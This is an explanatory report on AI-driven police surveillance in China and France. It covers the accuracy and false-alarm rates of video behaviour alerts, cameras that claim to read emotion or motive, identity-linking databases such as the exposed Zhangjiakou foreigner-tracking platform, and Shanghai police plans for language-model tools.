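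France has published unusually detailed results for alerts of this kind. In 2024 it let the Paris police, two transport operators and the city of Cannes try them during the Olympic Games and other large events. An independent committee evaluated the trial in a report on the government website Vie publique. It found the software broadly satisfactory for unauthorised entry, wrong-way movement and crowd density. During the Paralympics, Paris police recorded 401 crowd-density alerts, of which 42 were false, and 21 wrong-way alerts, none of them false. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, counted these alerts during the Olympics:

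| Alert | Correct | False | Useful to security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entry | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |

Three-quarters of the 2,085 alerts were correct, but only 14, or 0.7 per cent, were useful. A correct alert can still be useless, for example when a maintenance worker walks into a closed area. RATP also had so many staff in its stations during the Games that they often needed no alert.

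Many of the errors came from reducing a three-dimensional scene to a flat image. A passenger on the platform could appear to be on the track because their head and chest overlapped it in the image. Shadows, reflections, insects and branches moving in the wind also set off intrusion alerts. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. It had trouble counting tightly packed crowds from high cameras, while cameras too close to the public captured only parts of bodies.

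In Cannes, the wrong-way detection software could misjudge a slow or turning car after a break in the video stream, and during a marathon it had the permitted direction reversed. The French trial did not test detection of erratic driving, which is harder to define than driving the wrong way.

### Models trained on labelled events

Developers train models on videos that people have labelled, because no simple rule about position or speed separates a fight from a hug. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes UCF-Crime, a widely used collection of 1,900 long videos. It covers 13 kinds of event, including fighting, arson and arrest, as well as normal videos. A model that correctly learned all 13 categories would therefore raise an alarm when police arrest someone.

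The software cuts a video into short segments, turns each into an embedding and scores how likely it is to show trouble. Each of the 1,610 training videos has one label for the whole video, which doesn't show when the event happens. A common training method therefore pushes the highest segment score in a crime video above the highest segment score in a normal one. The trained model raises an alert whenever a segment's score passes a threshold.

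Such a model detects only what resembles its training examples, and it can learn to respond to the wrong features. In Cannes, software for detecting firearms reacted to outstretched arms and to someone scratching their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers carried close to the body. It improved after the city chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings, but it still confused bag straps and prams with weapons. Officers went out to check only one alert, which was for an unsharpened katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

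Even the benchmark labels used to score alerts are debatable. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists among its failure cases behaviour that leads up to an event but falls outside the labelled period. An alert during that behaviour counts as false, although it is the one police would most like to have.

Other models train only on uneventful footage and flag whatever looks different, so nobody has to collect examples of crime. Their weakness is that most unusual things are harmless. In two of the standard test sets, filmed on a pedestrian walkway in San Diego, the things labelled as anomalies are things like bicycles and carts.

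### Vision-language models

The newest method uses written descriptions instead of training on labelled events. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested one version in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*. A vision-language model first writes a short account of a clip. A second model estimates how strongly that account implies each label on a list, such as "fighting" or "normal", and the label with the highest score is chosen. The user can look for a new behaviour by adding a label to the list.

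These models need a lot of computing power, so developers limit how much video they analyse. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) divides video into two-second intervals and samples one frame a second, using the intervals before and after as context. A punch can fall between two sampled frames, and waiting for the next interval delays the alert. *MoG-VLM* (2026) uses motion to guide its analysis and treats a departure of 2.3 standard deviations from a running average as anomalous. This reduces computation, but a motion filter may miss someone standing still at a railing.

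Small models make many mistakes on short clips. Benschop and colleagues tested four open models on RWF-2000, a set of real videos labelled as fighting or normal. The models were between 82 and 86 per cent accurate and wrongly flagged between 8.5 and 24.5 per cent of the harmless clips. Showing a model a few examples first tended to improve its accuracy but also to increase false alarms.

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found the opposite bias. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, whether clips from campus cameras showed anything abnormal. With a general instruction, its alarms were nearly always correct, but it caught only about 5 per cent of the abnormal three-second clips. When the instruction named the behaviours to look for, the model at best caught 53 per cent, with 81 per cent of its alarms correct. Much stronger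 models have appeared since, but few of them are small enough to run on a camera.

### Accuracy in a new place

Researchers call this field video anomaly detection, and their standard score is the AUC, short for area under the curve:

AUC = probability that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal frame

In these tests, guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect ranking scores 100. On UCF-Crime, *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* lists 82.44 per cent for one existing method. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites 91.34 per cent for a trained method that scores whole videos and so does not have to find the moment of the crime. *AnyAnomaly* (2025) reached 79.7 per cent on ShanghaiTech, a set of campus scenes, with a vision-language model not trained on such data, though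 the model was told which kinds of anomaly the set contains.

The AUC measures ranking and does not depend on an alarm threshold, but a police force has to choose one. A system with a good AUC can still produce far too many alarms at the threshold needed to catch most events.

Models also tend to get high scores when they are tested on the same places they were trained on. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) built detectors from normal footage in one dataset and tested them on others. The average AUC fell from 70.4 per cent on the same dataset to 49.9 per cent on a new one, which is no better than guessing. The image encoder that scored highest on the same dataset had the lowest average on new ones, apparently because it had learned the background in more detail.

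Rashidi's detector was deliberately simple. It compared whole frames with stored normal frames, so a change of scenery was bound to cause errors. But the purpose-built model in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* did little better when trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime. Its AUC was 56.12 per cent, the highest of the methods compared in the paper.

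Removing the background helps. *VQ-VAD* (2026), which reduces people to moving skeletons, scored 75.09 per cent on ShanghaiTech after training only on normal movements from another dataset, compared with 80.55 per cent after training on ShanghaiTech itself. On HuVAD, a harder dataset, the equivalent scores were 57.40 and 65.33 per cent respectively. Skeletons don't capture cars or smoke, so this method covers only part of what police want to detect.

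Some of the loss comes from datasets defining anomalies differently, which no encoder can fix. *AnyAnomaly* points out that a person very close to the camera counts as an anomaly in one dataset and as normal in another. Similarly, running is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area. Someone has to tell the system which rules apply at each camera, so a town with 175 cameras has 175 places to describe.

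### The problem of rare events

Yaodu's planned 175 cameras show why even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. If each camera's footage gets one judgement every ten seconds, the system makes 175 × 8,640 = 1,512,000 judgements a day. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless scenes, and that two real events happen each day, of which it catches 90 per cent. The share of alerts that are real is then

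(*r* × *E*) / (*r* × *E* + *f* × (*N* − *E*))

where *r* is the share of events caught, *E* the number of events, *f* the false alarm rate and *N* the number of judgements. For simplicity, each event counts as one judgement. The system raises 0.0001 × 1,512,000, or about 151, false alarms and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true ones. Only 1.2 per cent of its alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 840,000.

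Computer security has the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

At 30 seconds each, Yaodu's 151 false alarms would take about an hour and a quarter a day to check, which is reasonable for catching nearly two real emergencies. But a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent is a generous assumption. At 8.5 per cent, the lowest rate in Benschop and colleagues' fight test, the same cameras would raise more than 128,000 false alarms a day. During the 2024 film festival in Cannes, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about 168 per camera per day, and none of those that officers examined required anyone to go to the scene. At the Cannes rate, Yaodu would get some 29,000 alarms a day, enough to keep ten people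 checking them around the clock.

Police can reduce the number in several ways, and the effects assumed here are only illustrations:

| Change | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share real | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151 | 1.8 | 1.2% | 10% |
| Group alerts, five false ones per cause | 30 | 1.8 | 5.6% | 10%, plus any event merged into another |
| Raise the threshold: 0.001% false, 60% caught | 15 | 1.2 | 7.4% | 40% |
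| Add a second model that rejects 95% of false and 10% of real alerts | 8 | 1.6 | 18% | 19% |

Grouping works only if false alarms come in bursts. If 151 false alarms were spread evenly, each camera would produce fewer than one a day, leaving nothing to group. In practice, a puddle or a repair crew can set off the same camera repeatedly. However, grouping may hide a second event within the first alert. RATP shortened the minimum gap between alerts for the same camera, zone and behaviour to 30 seconds because it was afraid of missing something on its crowded network.

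A higher alert threshold misses less obvious events, which may include the early ones police most want to catch. French operators often limited crowd-density alerts to more than five people per square metre, and they received none during the film festival. RATP set its threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics and only one before then, at a Taylor Swift concert. A system that produces few alerts may therefore be accurate or may be missing events, and an officer watching the screen cannot tell which.

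A second model can remove false alarms raised by a first model that needs little computing power. *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis* (2026) uses a vision-language model this way, to recheck the whole video and then selected parts. But if the second model sees only the clips the first flagged, it cannot recover events the first missed. It may also misread a blurred image in the same way as the first. With the best instructions in Yao and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would forward only about one of Yaodu's 1.8 real alerts a day.

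Measuring how many events the software misses requires someone to watch all the footage, or to stage events and see whether the software reacts. The French operators rarely did either. The French Senate found their results too limited to justify keeping or abandoning the technology, although all the users saw value in it.

Short demonstrations provide even less evidence about how often false alarms occur. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested camera-tampering alarms on 9.09 hours of video and recorded no false alarms. That result is still statistically consistent with up to 7.9 false alarms per camera per day, or almost 1,400 a day across 175 cameras.

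False alarms matter more if a machine acts on them. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog from the Chinese company Nexwise that fires a net at a person who raises a knife in front of it. Nexwise trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios and has sold its robots to 30 Chinese cities. Tay saw it at a police technology fair in September 2026, during a visit to China organised by the China Public Diplomacy Association. The paper gives no error rate for the robot.

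### Alerts meant to prevent suicide

*The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention*, a research review, notes that most existing systems send an alert only once a suicide attempt is in progress, for example when someone has climbed a fence. This avoids having to judge whether a person lingering by a bridge is in danger, waiting for a friend or photographing the river.

*Towards Building a Visual Behaviour Analysis Pipeline for Suicide Detection and Prevention* (Li, Onie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to detect earlier signs. The software finds and tracks each pedestrian, estimates the position of their joints and uses a trained model to classify what they are doing from 30 frames at a time. Fixed rules then check for warning signs that suicide researchers had identified in real footage, such as leaning with the head down, staying in one place for a long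 time or repeatedly walking back and forth.

The team tested the software on footage from a site in Australia, but actors played the people in crisis because access to real recordings was restricted. The preliminary results show that the software can recognise the behaviours, but the test did not measure how many people in real danger display them.

*Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk* (Mishara, Bardon and Dupont, 2016) used real cases, analysing recordings of 60 people who had attempted suicide in Montreal's metro. According to Li and colleagues' summary, two behaviours, leaving belongings on the platform and pacing to and from its edge, identified 24 per cent of the attempts without a false alarm. Those signs would have missed the other 76 per cent. Far more people cross a city's bridges than appear in any research sample, so false alarms could still occur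 there.

Even so, this may be the best use of an imprecise alert. If a trained member of staff responds by asking whether someone is all right, a false alert causes a minute of mild embarrassment. It does more harm if it brings police who demand identification.

### Cameras that claim to read emotion, health and motive

At the June 2026 police equipment fair in Beijing, the video surveillance supplier Tiandy showed a camera designed, according to Zhang, to measure heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen in up to six people at once. They have to stand in front of it for about ten seconds, and Tiandy recommends it for areas where people wait for interrogation. Lianxin Technology offered an AI system that analyses a face for 8 to 12 seconds and reports on personality, emotional stability, "core motivations" and the risk of committing a crime. Both products need the subject to face the camera,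 so they are poorly suited to street surveillance.

Some of the claims are more plausible than others. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, which a camera can detect in good light if the person keeps still. Measuring blood pressure this way is much harder. Tiandy says its results are more than 90 per cent accurate but, in Zhang's account, does not define accuracy. If the figure means an error of up to 10 per cent, a true systolic pressure of 130 could appear as anything from 117, which is normal, to 143, which is high.

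A correct reading would still not explain itself. Innocent people's hearts also race when they are waiting for an interrogation.

Reading emotion from expressions has a weaker basis. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies and concluded that facial movements do not reliably reveal what someone feels. Angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating, so software can recognise a scowl correctly and still be wrong about the anger. The Star's *AI-enabled 'covert' detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* (2024) described a similar product, a camera system that was supposed to assess detainees' moods from more than 20 facial expressions.

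Motive is even harder to measure with a camera. Lianxin says it based its model on 80 million human samples, but a large sample helps only if someone knew the true motives of the people in it. Labels taken from questionnaires or police files would have taught the model to predict questionnaire answers or arrests rather than motives. The company has registered with China's internet regulator, but registration does not test whether software can recognise a motive.

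Lianxin says more than 30 police stations have deployed its technology, and it suggests using the risk level in decisions about detention. Another exhibitor, Anhui Wuyu Security Technology, says institutions from the military to kindergartens use its cameras to screen job applicants. Officers can check a behaviour alert against the video, but the video cannot show whether the software misjudged a suspect's motive.

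## Joining records to follow a person

A text search or a behaviour alert can give police a clear picture of a stranger but not the person's name. To identify the person and learn where else they have been, police have to connect the picture to records held by other police offices, public services and companies.

### From a sighting to an identity number

Most of these connections rely on the 18-digit number on a Chinese citizen's identity card. People need the card to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for stand-up comedy, as Vivian Wang notes, so the same number appears in records that otherwise have little in common. Software can use the number to find all of a person's entries in separate tables of train tickets and hotel stays, combine them, and sort them by time. Database engineers call combining tables this way a join. The result is a history of the person's movements, such as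 a train at 9:10, a hotel at 14:30 and a camera outside a restaurant at 19:05.

Getting from the street to the number is harder, and mistakes can happen with every kind of sighting.

| Sighting | Link to an identity number | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Comparison with identity card photographs | The software picks someone who looks similar |
| Number plate | Vehicle registration | Somebody borrowed the car |
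| Phone | SIM card registration | A relative registered the SIM card |

Police can link a face to an identity very quickly. *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) describes how police in Shenzhen stopped a woman for jaywalking. When she refused to show her ID card, they photographed her with a phone, and their system identified her within moments.

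Phone data was harder to get because the state-owned phone companies often didn't want to share sensitive or lucrative data with local authorities, so some police forces bought scanners that collect the identification codes of passing phones. In April 2019, police in Zhengzhou, a city in central China, installed two scanners and four cameras at the gates of an apartment complex. If a face and a phone turned up at the same place and time, the software rated them more likely to belong to the same person.

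Over four days the scanners detected more than 67,000 phones, or about 12 a minute if each phone passed once. A face at the gate could therefore belong to the owner of any of a dozen phones. If the same face came back on another day, an average of only about 0.002 strangers' phones (12 × 12 / 67,000) would be near it both times. Two sightings could be enough to single out a person's phone, unless they were with the same companion both times, like a couple who leave home together every morning.

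In practice, the cameras captured about 8,700 different faces, and the software matched only about 3,000 phones to faces, with varying confidence. That is less than 5 per cent of the phones. Many people probably passed only once or never showed their face clearly. A construction crew removed the equipment that November, after the reporters asked surveillance companies about it.

### The design in the 2018 handbook

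In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security ordered police to pool their records. According to Human Rights Watch, a regulation that year required provincial "Police Clouds", which were to form the basis of a national database. The most expensive one the organisation found, in Tianjin, cost about Rmb27 million.

A 277-page handbook on smart policing from Tsinghua University shows how engineers expected the pooling to work. It dates from 2018, so it is evidence of the design then, not of what police have now. According to NetAskari's analysis, much of the book covers the technical groundwork for sharing and storing data. Police offices need common formats and interfaces before they can exchange records. Software then has to clean the incoming records, remove duplicates and store the rest so that a search through data on 1.3 billion people doesn't take too long.

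The handbook also proposes a single identifier for every person, including people who have no national identity number. The identifier would be a hash, a short code computed from several pieces of information, such as a name, a birth date and a phone number. The same information always produces the same code, so the software can compare two codes instead of several fields.

The method depends on accurate input. With an ordinary hash function, a single wrong digit in a birth date produces a completely different code, so the database records one person as two. Hashing too little information can merge different people into one. If 100,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, each date will belong to four or five of them on average, and a hash of only name and birth date would treat those four or five as the same person.

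Screenshots in the handbook show an application that police in Hunan province used. An officer could see how many former convicts, drug users and members of ethnic minorities were in the area. Other screens showed hotel check-ins as they happened, train and plane journeys, and a diagram of who phoned whom. The most detailed screen combined a person's movements with call records, social media accounts and bank records, and could warn that a "high-risk" individual had arrived. NetAskari concludes that an officer needed only a login and internal permission, not a court order.

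Screenshots can't show how complete or accurate the records were. NetAskari adds that police in Xinjiang and other sensitive areas were sometimes waiting at the station or airport when foreign reporters arrived. This fits the Hunan design, but a ticket in the reporter's name would have been enough to alert the police.

### The exposed platform in Zhangjiakou

In January 2026 Marc Hofer, a German journalist who writes the NetAskari blog and used to report from China, found his photograph and passport number on an unprotected website called the Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel. Its developers had apparently built it for the police in Zhangjiakou, a ski destination near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. According to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, the login page already had a username and password filled in. The site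 had disappeared by May.

The New York Times, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop, reported that the platform had entries for nearly 12,000 people. According to its dashboard, it tracked more than 700 foreign residents of Zhangjiakou, so most of the people in it lived elsewhere. It included more than 300 foreign journalists, some of whom had never been to the city. It had separate folders for people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, foreign students and "key persons". It also grouped citizens of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the "Five Eyes Alliance", after the countries' intelligence-sharing arrangement.

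*Sharp Eyes*, by NetAskari, gives the most detailed account of what an operator could see. The journalists' files contained private phone numbers and identity photographs, which Hofer recognised as the kind officials take when reporters renew their visas. Train travel records gave a person's carriage and seat. Profiles had fields for hotels, hospital visits and how often cameras had recorded the person. Foreign students' files also listed their religion, marital status, subject of study and the exact times when cameras recorded them entering the campus.

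One field covered petrol purchases. Hofer guesses that this reflects officials' fear of protesters setting themselves on fire. NDTV refers instead to "gas bills" and utility payments, probably because it misread "gas", the American word for petrol.

Some of the platform's data came from a private business, the nearby Thaiwoo ski resort. The platform listed the resort's Chinese and foreign visitors, with their names, photographs and passport details. Some of the photographs came from face recognition at the ski gates. One photograph showed an American journalist in his snow gear, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance*.

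A few journalists had a tag translated as "traceable" or "trackable". Selecting one of these journalists opened a window with more detail on their movements. One was Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the Telegraph, whose file contained 78 camera sightings at a single junction and others at supermarkets and subway stations.

Zheng (2026) writes in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, that the system can automatically warn police when a tagged person enters their area. There is less evidence for these warnings than for the tag. NetAskari's account mentions automatic advance warning only as something the security services would appreciate. In *Reading the Zhangjiakou Foreign-Personnel Platform Story on the Facts Alone*, Hamamoto (2026) could not confirm it from the other coverage. Zhangjiakou's police presumably wanted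 such warnings, since they would have little other use for a list of Beijing journalists, but nobody has documented a warning that led officers to a reporter.

The platform was a demonstration version with no connection to live data. Everyone in it had the same "risk level" of 63 per cent, which was almost certainly a placeholder, and other fields were blank or contained dummy text. The list of journalists dated from around 2021, so it included people who had since left China, including Hofer. During the three months he watched the site, its developers made only minor changes and its database became unstable.

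The personal data was real, however, so the platform is stronger evidence than a sales brochure. Someone had obtained official visa photographs and a ski resort's visitor records and put them in the same system. Hofer also saw a log of recent logins that listed several police stations, although test accounts could have produced it. The New York Times linked the platform to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells surveillance equipment to police and filed a patent for a nearly identical design in 2023. Neither the company nor the Zhangjiakou police responded to the newspaper. It is not known whether officers ever used the platform in their work.

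### Graphs of people seen together

The Zhangjiakou platform also drew relationship graphs, in which each person is a point and a line joins two people if the software classifies them as connected. Zheng reports that the platform based these lines on how often cameras captured people interacting and how much time they spent together. An officer could start with one reporter and see whom the reporter met, including people who were not on any police list.

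Software can build such a graph from ordinary sightings. It identifies each face, finds pairs that appear at the same camera within a short interval, and adds one to the pair's count each time. Once the count passes a limit, it draws a line between the two people. But people also coincide by chance. Suppose two strangers each pass a junction every working day at a random minute between 8:00 and 8:30. They will pass in the same minute on about one day in 30, or about eight times in 250 working days. Two friends who meet there once a month would coincide 12 times a year, which is not many more than the strangers.

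A better measure compares the count with what chance would produce:

strength of link = observed meetings / meetings expected by chance

The two commuters would score about 1. The friends would score far higher if they pass the junction only when they meet, because chance would then explain almost none of their 12 meetings. Neither NetAskari nor Zheng describes such a correction in the Zhangjiakou software. Without one, a graph of people on a busy street would consist largely of commuters.

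Adding other records also helps to separate friends from strangers, since two strangers who pass the same camera on their commute are unlikely to share a hotel room. In 2019 a subsidiary of the electronics company Hisense filed a patent for relationship models of people involved in police cases. NetAskari's *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* lists the links the patent covers, including living together, travelling together, phone calls, social media contacts and shared use of a vehicle. But even a correct link shows only that two people have some connection, so a reporter's dentist could look much the same as the reporter's secret source.

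### Pudong's City Brain

Officials outside the police also join records. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, launched a system called the City Brain in 2018 to combine information from across the local government. It tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and breaches of waste disposal rules. Western media reported in 2021 that the system was connected to at least 290,000 cameras.

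Ryan and colleagues describe three layers: a district centre at the top, town platforms in the middle, and small neighbourhood and village platforms at the bottom. An alarm can start with a local camera and travel up to the district, where officials also see information from other towns.

A 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, shows what the middle layer does. The town wanted a platform that would analyse 2,300 video sources together with data from water quality monitors, door sensors and home security equipment. The software, which the technology company Baidu supplied, had to spot illegal parking and street vendors, and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The document did not define what kind of gathering should set off an alarm.

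The alarms go to the City Brain, and the procurement document does not show that police receive all of them. But the City Brain and the police's systems are closely connected. A Shanghai media outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police, and another article that year described the City Brain as an upgrade of an earlier "Public Security Brain". If the 8,000 figure is accurate, police received only a small share of the district's video at the time, since it is less than 3 per cent of the number of cameras counted two years later.

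The district has since decided to rebuild much of this system. In 2025 Pudong's development and reform commission approved a project that includes software to collect data and video, analyse the video with AI and supply applications to the district, its towns and its neighbourhoods. The planned applications include everyday dispatching and tracking issues that upset residents.

Sharing makes sense for a city because a camera that watches for flooding can also help find a missing child, and the city pays for it only once. Sharing also lets police gain a new source of information without buying anything. Even a complete tally of police tenders would miss the cameras and software in Zhangjiang's contract.

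### Contracts for personal profiles

Some authorities pay specifically for software that builds personal profiles. In 2024 SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company, won a $2 million contract in Dongguan, a large manufacturing city in southern China. Vivian Wang reports that the company was to profile mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact book entries.

Each of these sources fills a gap in the others. A phone's usual location at night shows roughly where its owner lives, and a delivery record can supply the exact address. The contact book adds relationships, sometimes labelled "landlord" or "aunt", and includes people who gave their details only to a friend.

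The Dongguan contract was worth roughly Rmb14 million, more than any budget in the Financial Times sample. Smaller authorities can buy less ambitious versions. SDIC Intelligence also won a $200,000 contract to give a county government in south-western China a platform for analysing where people go and when.

In 2025, the Putuo branch of Shanghai's Public Security Bureau bought a "Holistic Personnel Archive System," also for about $200,000. The supplier was Wansi Information Technology, a regular police contractor. As with other purchases, the contracts do not prove that officers use the software.

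A 2026 tender on the Shanghai Government Procurement website shows how much routine work such a system requires. Putuo's police wanted at least 15 people to run their data operations. The estimated workload included extracting 20 million records, checking 300 tables for errors, applying 70 kinds of label, running 20 interfaces for sharing data and building 15 data-mining models. Over time, the labour needed to keep a $200,000 profile screen accurate could easily cost more than the screen itself.

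### Incompatible and missing records

The simplest failures occur when two databases describe the same person differently. One may store a birth date as 4 March 1990 and another as 90/03/04, or one may have an old address. Software can convert dates, but it can't determine which address is right. Foreigners are harder to follow across databases than Chinese citizens, because they may appear under a Latin or a Chinese name and their passport numbers usually change on renewal. The 2021 passport numbers in the Zhangjiakou platform may therefore no longer match some reporters' current travel records.

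Even Shanghai, one of the best-equipped cities in China, is still cleaning up its basic household records. The city's police want to link them into a network of relatives using identity numbers, names and birth dates, according to another 2026 tender on Shanghai Government Procurement. The contractor would have to remove duplicates, errors and contradictions, and provide models that infer missing family relationships and suggest whom a file without an identity number might belong to.

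The contractor has to label at least 87.5 million items and extract data with 99.9 per cent accuracy. If that standard applied to every item, up to 87,500 could still be wrong. Relationships inferred by a model, such as who someone's father is, may be less accurate because the extraction standard does not cover them.

Other records are missing because agencies don't want to share them with rivals, or because an officer never entered them. NetAskari calls poor data entry a major weakness of the earlier systems, since many local officers lacked training. Automatic collection has reduced this problem, but an officer may not notice the gaps that remain, because a night with no hotel record looks the same in a joined history whether the person stayed at home or the hotel's connection failed.

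### How one wrong match spreads

A wrong match does more damage in a joined system than in a single database. Suppose the software wrongly matches a passer-by on a station camera to a teacher called Li. The system then adds a journey she never made to her history, and the relationship graph may connect her to the people who walked beside the stranger. If one of them is a key person, an officer may start looking into Li's phone calls. Deleting the original match will not remove those later entries unless the software recorded where each one came from, and other offices may already have received copies.

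Small error rates also add up. If a history depends on five links, each is right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, nearly one history in ten would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent).

Joining records can also expose errors. If Li's phone was at her school when a camera match placed her at the station, the software could reject the match or flag it for an officer to check. But the error may go unnoticed if the software simply adds both sightings to the file. Mozur and Krolik note that phone and identity data also make it easier to match faces that cameras caught at a bad angle.

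### Databases that anyone could open

The Zhangjiakou login page was one of several lapses. In 2019 the digital rights group EFF wrote about an exposed database that tracked the locations of about 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. Mozur and Krolik found the records of 482 residents of one housing complex in eastern China on an unprotected server, including their identity numbers, family status and Communist Party membership. The server also stored the entries and exits of residents who used the face recognition gates. Nearby networks exposed details of 8,570 more people.

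Contractors can be a weak point even when a database has a password. One company, Shenfenbao, had real-time access to the guest records of about 1,200 hotels in Xiamen. To demonstrate the product, a salesman typed in a common name and brought up three guests with their room numbers, check-in times and home addresses. Chinese media have reported that people with access to such data have sold private details to fraudsters and suspicious spouses, sometimes for a few dollars per person.

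Hofer also found an open dashboard in which all the data was fake. It was a "provincial-level holographic archive system" that appeared to come from Guizhou province and listed hospital visits, criminal records and the 186 phone contacts of a man called Zhang Wei. The software was very basic, and the server was in the United States. Hofer concluded that the system might have been anything from a quick sales demonstration to a student's homework.

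Police try to make suppliers more careful. Putuo's 2026 tender makes the contractor liable for losses from security accidents and deducts 50 of 100 quality points for a serious leak. A contractor that scores below 60 has to correct the work, but still receives 80 per cent of the fee if the work passes the second assessment.

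## Language models in police work

Police record much of what they know about a case in sentences, not database fields. An incident report may have separate boxes for the time and address but leave the important part, such as a neighbour heard sharpening something on the landing, to a paragraph that is rarely searched. Joining tables by identity number does not help with such text. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of writing to predict what comes next, can read, sort and summarise it. This makes existing records much quicker to use, though it adds no new facts about anyone.

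### From an officer's question to an answer

Three Shanghai police tenders from 2026 describe how the police plan to use language models. The tender for the city's population management system includes an assistant that answers officers' questions about household registration and identity cards. It searches 42 public notices and more than 100 policies, not records about people. The software finds relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The traffic police's tender adds software that turns a question in everyday language into a database query.

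The same steps could work on incident reports, for example when an officer asks whether anyone has threatened people with a knife near the East Street market since June.

1. The model picks out the place, the period and the type of event, and turns them into database filters.
2. The database applies the filters and returns 240 reports.
3. An embedding search, like the one for images, ranks the reports by how closely their meaning matches the question. A report of a man "waving a cleaver" ranks high even if it never mentions a knife.
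4. The software gives the model the top eight reports and tells it to answer only from them and cite their numbers.
5. The model writes that a man in a grey jacket threatened stallholders three times, twice on 9 June and once on 21 June.
6. The officer opens the three reports. The two from 9 June are calls from different witnesses to one quarrel, and the man on 21 June was a fishmonger carrying his own knife.

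The correct answer is one threat. Every detail in the model's answer came from a real report, but the model combined them incorrectly, so an officer who only checked that the reports existed would have missed the mistake.

The search can also fail before the model starts writing. If there were 34 knife threats and the model receives only eight reports, it cannot count the threats correctly, so the software has to recognise a counting question and send it to the database instead. If the first step picks the wrong market, the model may state without qualification that nothing happened.

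The contract for Shanghai's registration assistant requires it to reply within ten seconds on average and be right 75 per cent of the time. It must also handle about 100 questions a minute at peak times, so it could give 25 wrong answers a minute and still meet the contract. That accuracy may be tolerable when an officer asks which form a resident needs, but it would be very poor for questions about suspects. Answers about suspects are also harder to test because there is no published rule to check them against.

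### What Shanghai's police have ordered

The traffic police want a model that labels incident reports. An officer types the name of a label, the model writes a definition, and the software applies it to a batch of old reports. The officer checks the results and adjusts the definition until it works. The software then labels new reports automatically. The design is sensible because someone tests each label before the software applies it unsupervised.

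They also want software that drafts response plans. It would extract the event type, time, place and casualties from an incoming report, use a decision tree to choose a procedure, and suggest which officers and equipment to send. Officers could edit the plan before confirming it, and the system would log their changes and learn from them. The traffic police list automatic plans as a medium-term goal and broader decision support as a long-term one.

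Shanghai's police bureau provides shared models and computing power, and each department adds its own knowledge base and applications rather than building a separate model from scratch. The traffic police also plan to train smaller models for their own field. Police elsewhere could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply, since most of the specialist work is preparing documents they already have.

The tender for Shanghai's case-handling system, which has to serve nearly 50,000 users, is the most ambitious of the three. Its legal language model would summarise cases, draw up timelines and look for contradictions between statements about when, where and how something happened. Comparing statements by hand is tedious, since a case with 12 statements has 66 pairs to check. The software would also recommend penalties for minor offences and draft documents, including requests to detain a suspect.

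Some functions are for supervising the police themselves. The software would flag officers who don't take complaints seriously, as well as investigations that seem aimed at taking a company's money.

Another part of the system would transcribe recordings of police responding to incidents and sort them into fights, disputes, thefts, frauds and requests for help. It would also search the text for knives, threats to kill, suspected mental illness and the involvement of minors. The police require at least 95 per cent accuracy for each of the five categories, but a program could meet this target for a rare category without ever detecting it. If fraud makes up 3 per cent of the recordings and accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, a program that always answers "no" would be 97 per cent accurate.

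The tender sets no such figure for the case summaries or the search for threats, where mistakes could matter more. People shout "I'll kill you" in quarrels without meaning it, and a transcript is weak grounds for suspecting mental illness. The contractor has 12 months from signing to finish the system, so officers may not use all of it before 2027.

### The rush to adopt DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download it, so a police force could run it on its own network without sending case files to an outside company. In February, Hangzhou announced that its City Brain, a city management platform like Pudong's, had integrated DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. Ryan and colleagues found that many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year, often mentioning risk prediction, dispatch and data analysis.

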